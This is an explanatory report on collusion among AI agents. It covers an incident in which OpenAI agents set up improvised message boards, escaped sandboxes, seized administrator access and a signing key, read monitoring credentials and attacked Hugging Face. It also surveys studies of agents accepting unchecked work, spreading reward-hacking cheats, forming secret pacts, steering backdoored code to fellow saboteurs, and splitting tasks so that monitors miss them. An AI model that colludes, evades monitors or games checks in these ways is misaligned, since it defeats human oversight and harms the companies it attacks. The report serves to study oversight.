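Nobody outside OpenAI has tested its causal explanation. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the model's training or the message boards from May and most of June. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published or check its claims. OpenAI also removed some details about the research model's training from the investigators' report, saying they were commercially sensitive.

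OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July. The company told the investigators that even its own researchers could no longer run it. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that nobody can test the model on new tasks.

OpenAI reviewed millions of attempts and had little obvious reason to invent an explanation that implicates its training methods. But a search of past transcripts cannot show what agents would have done after different training, only when a behaviour appeared and what they were thinking at the time. OpenAI accordingly says only that it "believes" the behaviour began through generalisation.

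Its description of the incident as an "outlier scenario" is less convincing, because several of its researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. An attack on another company may have required a rare combination of circumstances, but the models had repeatedly communicated in the way that made it possible.

Even the part of the incident that outsiders could examine was hard to understand. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims changed greatly during their last visit, when they first learned of the lead agent. He concluded that researchers lack good methods for understanding what large groups of agents are doing. Explaining where the agents' aims came from requires evidence that is even harder to get.

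### An experiment that could decide it

The missing evidence is a comparison between models that differ only in their training. A developer could train four versions of a model from the same saved copy, for the same length of time. Two would practise some tasks with the collaboration tool, while the other two would do equally demanding tasks alone. Within each pair, one model would train in fully sealed sandboxes, and the other in sandboxes with a shared store where agents could leave notes. The sealed models could not have learned from experience to use an improvised channel, because they would never have had one.

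The developer would then give all four models tasks to do alone, in a closed system with no internet access. Some tasks would be solvable and others impossible, with equal running time for both. Each agent could write to a shared store that its instructions did not mention. The store would be empty for some agents and would contain a planted note for others, supposedly from another agent asking for help.

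| Cause | Result to expect |
|---|---|
| Habit learned with the collaboration tool | Models trained with the tool leave and answer more notes, even if they trained in sealed sandboxes |
| Reward hacking | All four models ask for help when stuck, but seldom answer when answering brings them nothing |
| Impossible tasks | Agents rarely use the store when their task is solvable |
| Training with an improvised channel | Models trained with a shared store use it most, whether or not they had the tool |
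| Following peers | Agents seldom write in an empty store but often join in once they find a note |

Several of these results could occur together, and their relative sizes would show how much each cause contributes. The developer could train another model with the tool but reward its agents only for carrying out an orchestrator's requests. If that model helped strangers only when told to, while a model trained on a team reward helped them without being told, the developer could distinguish obedience from concern for the group. Deducting points from an agent's score for each answer it gives would show whether it helps only when helping doesn't lower its score.

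Each agent would need its own store, because a thousand agents sharing one board influence one another so much that they count as little more than a single observation. The number of agents needed depends on how common the behaviour is. If 5% of agents left a note without tool training and 10% did so with it, about 430 agents per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, the test would need about 23,500 agents per model, which is still within the range of what OpenAI launched in July.

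Training the models is the expensive part. Outside researchers could do it with smaller open models, but a negative result would mean little, because a weaker model might never find a way to send messages through a software store. They could also test GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks without training anything. This would show whether a publicly available model still looks for other agents when it should be working alone, but not how it learned to.

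## Can agents learn to collude after training?

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, but agents might still learn to collude through in-context learning, even if their training never rewarded collusion. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested this by giving trained models a memory, a shared record or a private channel and observing how they used it.

### A rule that agents cannot follow

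Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, designed a game in which two agents review each other's work over ten episodes. In each episode, each agent does its own task, such as checking whether a short program meets its specification. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete work log, which lists every tool call. Logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but each agent can send only about 1,000 characters, so an agent that follows the rule must reject every time.

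The agents review each other's work and start out following a rule to reject it when the raw log is missing. The work is usually correct, so rejecting it is usually the wrong verdict. An agent earns 10 points if its own verdict is right and another 10 if the other agent's verdict is right. After each episode, it learns which verdicts were wrong and writes itself a private note to read in later episodes. After a few episodes, one agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accepted the work. *PROVE*, which retrains a model against this behaviour, reports that pairs of agents began to accept each other's unchecked work in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

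*PROVE* explains why with a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that the other agent's work is correct. Without the log, an agent earns $10p$ points on average by accepting and $10(1-p)$ by rejecting, so accepting scores higher whenever $p$ is above one half. In this game $p$ is about 0.87, so the agent averages about 8.7 points by accepting and 1.3 by rejecting.

A designer might try to fix this with a penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose a right verdict scores $+1$, a wrong one scores $-1$, and accepting bad work costs a further $\lambda$. The average scores are then

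$$\text{accept: } p-(1-p)(1+\lambda), \qquad \text{reject: } (1-p)-p,$$

and rejecting is better only if

$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.87$, the penalty has to exceed about 11 times the reward for a right verdict. In the game's own points, that is a fine of about 57 where a right verdict earns 10. The threshold rises to 36 at $p = 0.95$ and 196 at $p = 0.99$. A penalty that worked for one generation of models could therefore be too small for the next. As agents improve, bad work becomes rarer, so the penalty applies less often, while a reviewer that obeys the rule turns down more good work.

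Agents usually relaxed the rule in their own notes before they broke it. In the runs that Shi and colleagues released, all 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents and 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. Opus agents that had been rejecting accepted in the next episode 97.2% of the time after writing such a note, and never after writing a note that left the rule unchanged.

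It is less clear that the two agents are cooperating, since each might learn the same lesson separately from the same feedback. *PROVE* pairs an ordinary Qwen agent with one that has been through the retraining and mostly follows the rule. The ordinary agent still accepted without the log in 69% of its verdicts, almost as often as when paired with another ordinary agent (72.5%), so it did not need a partner that reciprocated.

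The scoring also pushes the agents the same way. Each agent earns points for both verdicts, so their totals are always equal, which amounts to a team reward. But this reward exists only in the agents' instructions and feedback, and no algorithm uses it to adjust the model.

### What keeps the agents approving?

Some pairs do make a deal. One Gemini agent proposed that, since neither could send a full log, they should both accept whenever the other's conclusion seemed reasonable. Such a deal might collapse once it stopped benefiting the agents, or once one of them left. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with a version of the game that used only programming tasks and allowed two rounds of messages.

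Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had accepted without the log in two episodes, then saved their memories. This produced 15 saved pairs for each of three models. Cahyono could then resume the same pair several times, changing one thing each time. The table gives the share of episodes after resuming in which both agents accepted without the log.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
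|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

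The reward was necessary to start the collusion, since pairs that never received one did not collude in any episode. Once pairs had learned to collude, removing the reward made little difference. Even telling agents that rewards had ended lowered the collusion rate for only one model, and not consistently across its pairs.

The penalty had a weak effect, perhaps because agents had little chance to notice that rejecting had become the better choice. It deducted 10 points for every acceptance without the log. If the other agent's work was correct 87% of the time, rejecting would then have scored 2.6 points more on average. But whenever the work was correct, accepting gained 10 points and lost 10, the same result as rejecting. The two choices scored differently only in the rare episodes with bad work, and the penalty ran for just four episodes. An audit message that spelled out the violation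 worked much better on GPT-6 Luna, but not on the other two models.

Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping the memory of one member of the pair. With the reward off, the wiped agent always rejected, so the pair no longer colluded. The remaining GPT-6 Luna agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts, the DeepSeek agent in 99% and the Gemini agent in 56%. Telling the GPT-6 Luna agents that they had a new partner made no difference.

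With the reward on, the newcomer soon learned to accept as well. Among GPT-6 Luna pairs, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents started afresh. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer came from a different developer.

By contrast, when the Q-learning sellers were paired with sellers they had not trained with, their high prices mostly collapsed. The language models had come to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, and they could do so with any other agent.

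That conclusion was stored in the agents' memory, but where depended on the model. Deleting the past chat ended the collusion for GPT-6 Luna, cut it to 45% for Gemini and had no effect on DeepSeek, which may have drawn the same conclusion from other parts of its history. In a small trial with five GPT-6 Luna pairs, each agent could see only its last five episodes after the reward stopped, and collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

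The colluding agents could still review work carefully. Cahyono lifted the message limit so that complete logs could get through, and planted faults in one agent's work. The colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

The agents also did not seem loyal to each other. In one further test, an auditor asked GPT-6 Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete log, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent truthfully said no. None of the 60 answers covered for the partner. In another test, the partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for approval in return for an earlier favour. The agents agreed in 2 of 27 cases. These tests used ten pairs of agents, all running the same model, but they suggest that the agents had changed how they interpreted one rule without forming an alliance.

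The percentages in the table may be too high for agents in general, because Cahyono kept only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily. The kind of task also matters. When GPT-6 Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, the notice that rewards had ended almost stopped the collusion, which occurred in one episode in 25.

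### Cheating that spreads

In the review game, agents learn from feedback on their own verdicts. They can also learn a forbidden shortcut by seeing another agent get away with it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The design and predictions of each experiment were fixed in advance.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent that could not complete the task was supposed to stop and explain why. When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated.

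In teams, agents could also open a file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The system labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of the cheating in teams came from the instructions rather than from teammates. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents given that sentence often cheated even when working alone (30 of 68), while only 4 of 68 team members with an empty file cheated when the sentence was left out.

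Labeling an earlier cheat as accepted had a large effect on whether agents copied it. When Vaid added a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. When a warning in the team chat said the test was faulty, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

However, rejected cheats still did harm, because they showed other agents how to pass the faulty test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

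When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when the same code appeared under a teammate's name. Most of the example's effect therefore seems to come from having a precedent, and only a little from the precedent being a teammate's.

Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. When the file for the second problem was empty, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%.

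Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Where the honest agents kept quiet, cheating reached 30% after three more rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated.

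Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often cheating would begin in ordinary work. Other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid cites a study of coding teams in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

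The same study, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), shows how behavior learned in training can spread from agent to agent through in-context learning. The study used reinforcement learning to produce agents that cheated on coding tasks, then had them work with other agents. The cheating spread through shared code, shared memory and plans written in ordinary language. It spread even from small open models to stronger commercial ones. A model that its developer trained carefully could therefore still pick up bad behavior from another model.

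An agent that copies another agent's cheating isn't clearly colluding, because it takes a shortcut for itself and gives nothing in return. Rose and colleagues would count the copying as collusion if the whole group cheated, because their definition treats observing another agent's past actions as communication. But copying is weak evidence that an agent wants to cooperate.

### Collusion on paper

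Agents that exchange messages can at least make a plan together. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they then carry it out. The researchers gave groups of agents tasks with a known best result, such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. They could calculate the value of every combination of choices, so they could measure collusion in the agents' actions as well as their messages.

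Their basic measure is regret, meaning the gap between the best available result and the actual one. For the whole group, it is the best total score minus the total the agents achieved. For a single agent $i$, it is

$$\delta_i = \max_{a}\, r_i(a, x_{-i}) - r_i(x),$$

where $r_i(x)$ is the agent's own score under everyone's actual choices $x$, and the first term is the best it could have scored by changing only its own choice $a$. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. For example, if two colluders could each have gained 1 more point and everyone else could have gained 4, the advantage is 3.

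The researchers then opened a private channel between two randomly chosen agents, without suggesting that they use it for anything improper. They tested 19 models this way. A language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and the average rating rose by 0.51 when the private channel was available. The average advantage rose by 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on what the agents did.

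Nakamura and colleagues report that 11 of the 19 models showed collusion in their actions, counting any increase in the pair's advantage as collusion. This count is not very informative, since about half of the models would show some increase by chance. They later ran GPT-4.1 mini, which had shown a large increase, 50 times and found a statistically significant advantage. They treat this finding as exploratory because they chose the model for its earlier result.

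Even the change in the messages could have an innocent explanation. In one of the researchers' examples from the private channel, an agent says which job it wants and suggests that the pair avoid choosing the same one, which is much the same as what a good teammate would write in public. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

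When the instructions told the two agents to maximise their joint score, their messages looked much more suspicious, and the pair's advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models. Yet agents often planned to collude and then made choices that did not help them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Agents running on Kimi K2, for example, gained little even when they could choose their jobs first, because they overlooked better options. In the hospital task, coalitions succeeded more reliably if they included the agent that controlled the supplies.

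A monitor that reads only messages could therefore flag plans that have no effect and miss a pair of agents that gains an advantage without writing anything suspicious.

### An offer of an unfair advantage

In the tasks built by Nakamura and colleagues, agents had a common goal and little reason to act against the rest of the group. Zeng and Rudzicz used games that rewarded players for beating the others. In both the bluffing game described earlier and a game about harvesting apples and cleaning a river, they offered an agent either a private channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the two of them. Both the agent and the partner it chose could refuse.

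The standard offer described each tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, often acknowledging the unfairness. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time.

The models' refusals depended on the offer's wording. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the mention of unfairness but kept the promise of private, exclusive access, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Adding an ethical concern to the offer cut acceptance to 16% or less among all the larger models, but an agent offering a secret deal has no reason to include one.

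A model may also refuse an unfair tool for reasons other than its unfairness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down tools that were open to all players on equal terms, so it may have been avoiding tools in general. Qwen accepted the fair tools and rejected the openly unfair ones, which is better evidence that it recognised the difference.

Four newer models were more selective about openly unfair offers. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the unfair channel in 6% of trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in none, though Claude Opus 5 always accepted it. When the wording was neutral and didn't mention an observer, all four accepted the channel every time.

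Zeng and Rudzicz had pairs of small open models play the bluffing game with the channel, and about three quarters of the pairs' private messages included a pact not to challenge each other. These agents' rate of challenging other players' claims fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points per game. Pairs with the strategic hints also stopped challenging each other, but they were following instructions in the hints. The results with the channel are better evidence because those agents worked out the pact themselves.

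This looks like real collusion, with a secret agreement, a joint gain and losers who did not know about it. But it is hard to say how worrying it is, because bluffing is the point of the game and the offer came from the game's designer, so using the channel could have seemed legitimate. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 52%, but most models' answers barely changed.

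The instructions also mattered. When GPT-4.1 was not told to maximise survival and points, it accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of 100%, though it still always accepted the channel.

### Agreements and coincidences among Claude agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments in which groups of Claude agents shared a market or a computer system. In one, three to eight agents sold the same product, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

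After the researchers removed every direct communication channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone do not establish it, since sellers with identical costs would also charge equal prices if they competed hard. To tell the difference, readers would need to know how far the shared price was above cost, which Anthropic does not report.

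Other experiments show how similarly copies of a model can behave without agreeing on anything. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They all flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million.

Agents that act alike may appear to cooperate, but acting alike can also undermine cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any given round by betraying the others, but everyone does better if nobody betrays anyone. Although the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. An observer who saw only that their moves matched might have thought they were cooperating.

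The sabotage experiment described earlier, in which three agents were converting a codebase to different languages, often ended peacefully with newer models. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the conversion their instructions called for.

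It is unclear whether that contest was collusion. It spared everyone a destructive fight, and a manager of the whole project might have been pleased. But the agents decided among themselves which instructions to abandon, and the people who gave those instructions had no say.

### Where do these dispositions come from?

The experiments suggest that current models readily treat past approval as permission, and that many will join a private arrangement if nobody points out what is wrong with it. The experiments do not show how the models came to behave this way, because none of them compares a model trained to work in teams with an otherwise identical model trained alone.

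If an agent's parameters are fixed and it starts cheating after it reads a teammate's code, the change must come from what it read. But earlier training determined how it responds to such code. Team training could have taught it to trust what teammates do. It could equally have picked up the habit of following precedent from human writing, or learned from ordinary programming tasks that passing the tests is what counts. Vaid's agents would behave the same way in each case, so their behavior can't show which kind of training was responsible.

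Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B date from 2024, and their developers probably did not use reinforcement learning to train them in teams. Both accepted every unfair tool that Zeng and Rudzicz offered them under the standard wording. In Vaid's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Cooperative training is therefore probably not necessary for either behaviour, though it could still strengthen them in newer models. However, the small models accepted the fair tools just as readily and may accept most offers, which weakens the evidence from the secret tools.

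Differences between current models are harder to interpret. Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, while pairs of Opus 4.6 agents colluded in 82% of episodes on one set of tasks in the review game, but the tasks and temptations differed as well as the models. The retraining in *PROVE* cut one model's collusion from 65% of episodes to 1%. This shows that training can change the behaviour, but it doesn't show what originally caused it.

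The experiments were also unlikely to detect the most distinctive effect that cooperative training would have, a willingness to help other agents at a cost to oneself. An agent that approves unchecked work, copies a cheat or joins a secret alliance usually expects to gain from it. Cahyono came closest to testing for loyalty, by asking agents to report a partner or do it a favour, and found almost none. OpenAI's agents in July, by contrast, gave away discoveries without asking for anything in return. In-context learning can explain how a shortcut spread among them once a few had found it, but it does not readily explain why they gave their discoveries away.

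## What does collusion do to oversight that relies on several agents?

Developers who use agents to check other agents can add a second check where a mistake would be serious, but it helps only if the two checks tend to fail on different occasions. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of the faults in a program both miss a given fault only 1% of the time if their misses are unrelated. If they have identical blind spots, they miss the same 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. If they collude, they pass every fault they have agreed to pass, however good each is at finding faults.

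This also changes how much an approval is worth. Suppose 20% of all changes to a program contain a fault, and reviewers always approve the sound ones. If $m$ is the chance that both reviewers pass a faulty change, the faulty share of the changes they approve is

$$\frac{0.2\,m}{0.2\,m + 0.8}.$$

| Reviewers | Faulty changes that pass | Faulty share of approved changes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.25% |
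| Identical blind spots | 10% | 2.4% |
| Colluding on every change | 100% | 20% |

When the reviewers collude on everything, their approval carries no information, because 20% of the changes were faulty before anyone looked.

Adding more reviewers doesn't help much if their errors overlap. If each copy of a model misses 10% of faults, and half of those are invisible to all copies, two copies together miss about 5.3% of faults and twenty copies miss 5%. A developer can measure this overlap by planting known faults and counting how many every reviewer misses. This test would not reveal collusion if the reviewers judge planted faults honestly and cover only for each other. Collusion can also increase the number of faults, since an agent that expects approval can introduce faults it would otherwise have avoided.

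### Saboteurs that choose their reviewers

*Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews* (2025) tested seven leading models in a simulation of agents that write and review code. Some agents were saboteurs with an incentive to insert a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker can use later. The simulation lasted 10 rounds, and the researchers ran it with 90 random seeds. Six of the seven models submitted impaired code in 34.9% to 75.9% of attempts. GPT-5 largely refused, submitting impaired code in at most 10% of attempts.

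Saboteurs could also choose who reviewed their code. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families sent 29.2% to 38.5% of their requests to other saboteurs, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Suppose saboteurs always approve each other's code and honest reviewers miss 10% of backdoors. Then 28% of backdoors would pass if saboteurs chose reviewers at random, and about 45% would pass if they chose other saboteurs 38.5% of the time.

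Over ten rounds, an agent could learn which reviewers approve its code and go back to them, so the preference may not reflect any understanding between the saboteurs. The researchers also supplied the incentive, so the results show how models behave when sabotage is rewarded, but not how often they would attempt it in ordinary work.

### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

A person with an off switch is also a check on agents, but this check can fail for a group even if it works for each member. An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and shut it down. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) asked in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* whether a group of corrigible agents is always corrigible.

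In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. The agent is unsure whether its action would be good or bad. The human knows, but sometimes makes the wrong choice. If the agent waits, the human will probably block a harmful action but may also block a useful one. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects to do at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off. If its belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this is true when

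$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ measures how erratic the human's choices are. Agents therefore defer when they are uncertain, and stop deferring when they are confident or think the human is unreliable.

In one example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them and the result is worth $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values of the campaigns run alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth $-0.48$, with $\sigma$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1. The limit for deferring is then 0.5, so if the other agent were switched off, each agent would ask the manager. The decision would be close because asking is worth 0.49 and launching is worth 0.48.

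The table shows what the two agents expect when both are active, with the first agent's value given first.

| | Second agent launches | Second agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First agent asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

The first agent does better by launching, whatever the second does. The second agent's best response is then to launch too, so the manager never gets to decide. If an agent asks first, the manager could choose to run only the other agent's campaign, which the agent that asked expects to lose money. Each agent launches to prevent that.

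This follows from the formula. If the second campaign is running, launching the first adds $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2 - u_2 = 0.4(u_1 - u_2)$. The first agent expects this to be worth 0.384, but the variance is only 0.32, so the limit for deferring has fallen to 0.16. If each campaign had its own budget and the values added up, launching the first would add $u_1$ as before, and both agents would ask. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigible agents always form a corrigible group in this additive case. They also show that small departures from additivity can break the result. For example, if running both campaigns brought a bonus of 0.15, an agent that valued its own campaign at 0.4 would no longer wait once the other was running.

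The agents in this example are not colluding. Each would expect a higher payoff if both asked, but they cannot communicate or make a binding agreement in the model. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues gives another example, in which two countries' cyber-defence systems detect the same threat. Each system gets 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act without waiting. Either choice is stable if each system expects the other to make it. In both examples, the human loses control because the agents cooperate too little.

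### Organisations that behave worse than their members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between individuals and groups in experiments with language models. Single agents and teams running the same model were given 12 tasks in which the most profitable solution conflicted with ethical behaviour. Ten were consulting jobs, such as raising a regional bank's profits, inspired by cases US federal agencies had brought against companies. The other two were software projects, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

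With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. In the consulting jobs, the researchers scored ethics against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Human raters judged 74 of the consulting proposals and gave those from teams an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the gap in the automated ethics scores.

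Much of the problem came from dividing up the work. An agent that only had to prepare financial projections did not consider whether the plan was ethical, whereas a single agent working alone saw the whole plan. Some team members raised concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped including them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One reviewer had written a balanced algorithm for recommending news, yet it approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible.

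Whether extra agents make a group more cautious depends on what happens when one of them refuses. Suppose each of five agents would refuse a task half the time, independently of the others. The group refuses 97% of the time if one refusal stops the work, but only 3% of the time if any willing agent can carry on alone. The consulting teams were closer to the second case, because agents that kept working could work around those that refused.

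The gap varied by model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 in the consulting jobs and almost disappeared in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no gap in most of their tests of GPT models. We can also learn little about trained coordination from these experiments, since none of them varied how a model had learned to work in teams. An agent that never considers ethics because its job is too narrow is not colluding, though leaving out colleagues who object looks somewhat like collusion.

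### What tests of single agents miss

Testing agents one at a time may miss behaviour that matters in a group. Suppose one agent in 10,000 leaves a note for other agents when it gets stuck. A test of 1,000 separate agents would have a 90% chance of finding no notes, while a run of 30,000 agents would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. One note could be enough to start a message board. The test also wouldn't show how agents respond to a note, because each agent would be alone. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that Wijk and colleagues counted on the board, about 700 took part in the July attack.

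Anderson notes that the system cards that developers publish with new models contain hardly any tests of groups of agents. Apart from some basic capability measurements, the only one Anderson found was Vending-Bench Arena, the simulation in which Claude models formed price cartels. It tests competing agents and doesn't show what happens when agents that should work separately discover each other.

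Monitoring each agent separately has a similar weakness, because a group can divide a harmful task into steps that look harmless. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude in this way for a spying campaign. According to Anderson, one Claude agent split the work into innocent-looking subtasks and others carried them out, which got past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. People directed that campaign, so it was not collusion between agents, but colluding agents could divide work in the same way.

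OpenAI's agents divided the work among themselves during the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI describes one agent that read four files from a public dataset without ever connecting to Hugging Face's internal servers. Other agents had put the files there after taking the data from servers they had broken into. A monitor that followed only the agent reading the files would have seen it open public files.

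### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem several weeks before the attack. Around late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. By then, agents were acting outside the company's systems as well as leaving notes in its software store. On 26 May, OpenAI reports, some used Hugging Face login tokens they had found exposed online to set up a relay on the site, which gave them a route to the wider internet. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) adds that agents were also looking for vulnerabilities in Hugging Face that month. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this activity to the July break-in.

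On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for ways to connect to other machines. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym hacking test. They saw that agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. It was possibly because probing a network looks much like doing what a hacking test asks.

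The store failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and plug-ins that let agents run commands on the store. They treated this as a security breach, taking the store offline, revoking credentials and blocking the route the agents had used. They also reported the vulnerability to the store's maker, JFrog. The tests resumed on 7 July with these fixes in place.

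The fixes addressed the break-in but not the agents' habit of looking for one another. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, although one team had seen the board in May and responders had identified it in June. The agents could exchange messages without the blocked route, and they had a new board within about a day of the tests resuming.

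Part of the explanation is that OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on employees' use of coding agents rather than on training and test runs. OpenAI also found that behaviour like this did not fit neatly into its categories for safety or security incidents. Afterwards, it started to write rules that name unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate.

OpenAI remained unaware of the attack for about a week. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether its own data was affected. It discovered its agents' role three days later.

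OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. The warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight, and it would help to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, but the company has not published that number. Staff read some of the agents' messages, but the information did not reach the people who decided whether to restart the tests. The agents did not defeat this oversight by hiding their messages from people.

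### What trained coordination adds

Many of these failures could occur without any training in cooperation. Copies of a model can share blind spots, splitting work into narrow jobs can leave nobody responsible for the whole, and staff can overlook a warning whatever caused the behaviour behind it. Agents can also all go wrong at once without communicating. Anderson gives the example of agents working in the same codebase or visiting the same website, where one harmful text could affect them all.

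Cooperative training could further weaken oversight by teaching agents to share what they find. Suppose two barriers protect a system, and each agent has a 1% chance of finding a way through each one. An agent working alone gets through both 0.01% of the time, and if 1,000 agents work separately, there is just under a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. If they share their discoveries, they will almost certainly find a way through both barriers, which all 1,000 can then use.

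Real barriers are more complex, and sharing does not always help this much. Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which coordinated groups found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. Sharing should matter more when an attack requires several discoveries in sequence. In the Hugging Face attack, for instance, agents built on the login details that one of them had posted.

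Agents can use what earlier agents discovered, even after the earlier agents have stopped. On 19 July, agents running on another internal OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the software store, and used it to make themselves administrators. A monitor is not an independent check if the agents it watches can get control of it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

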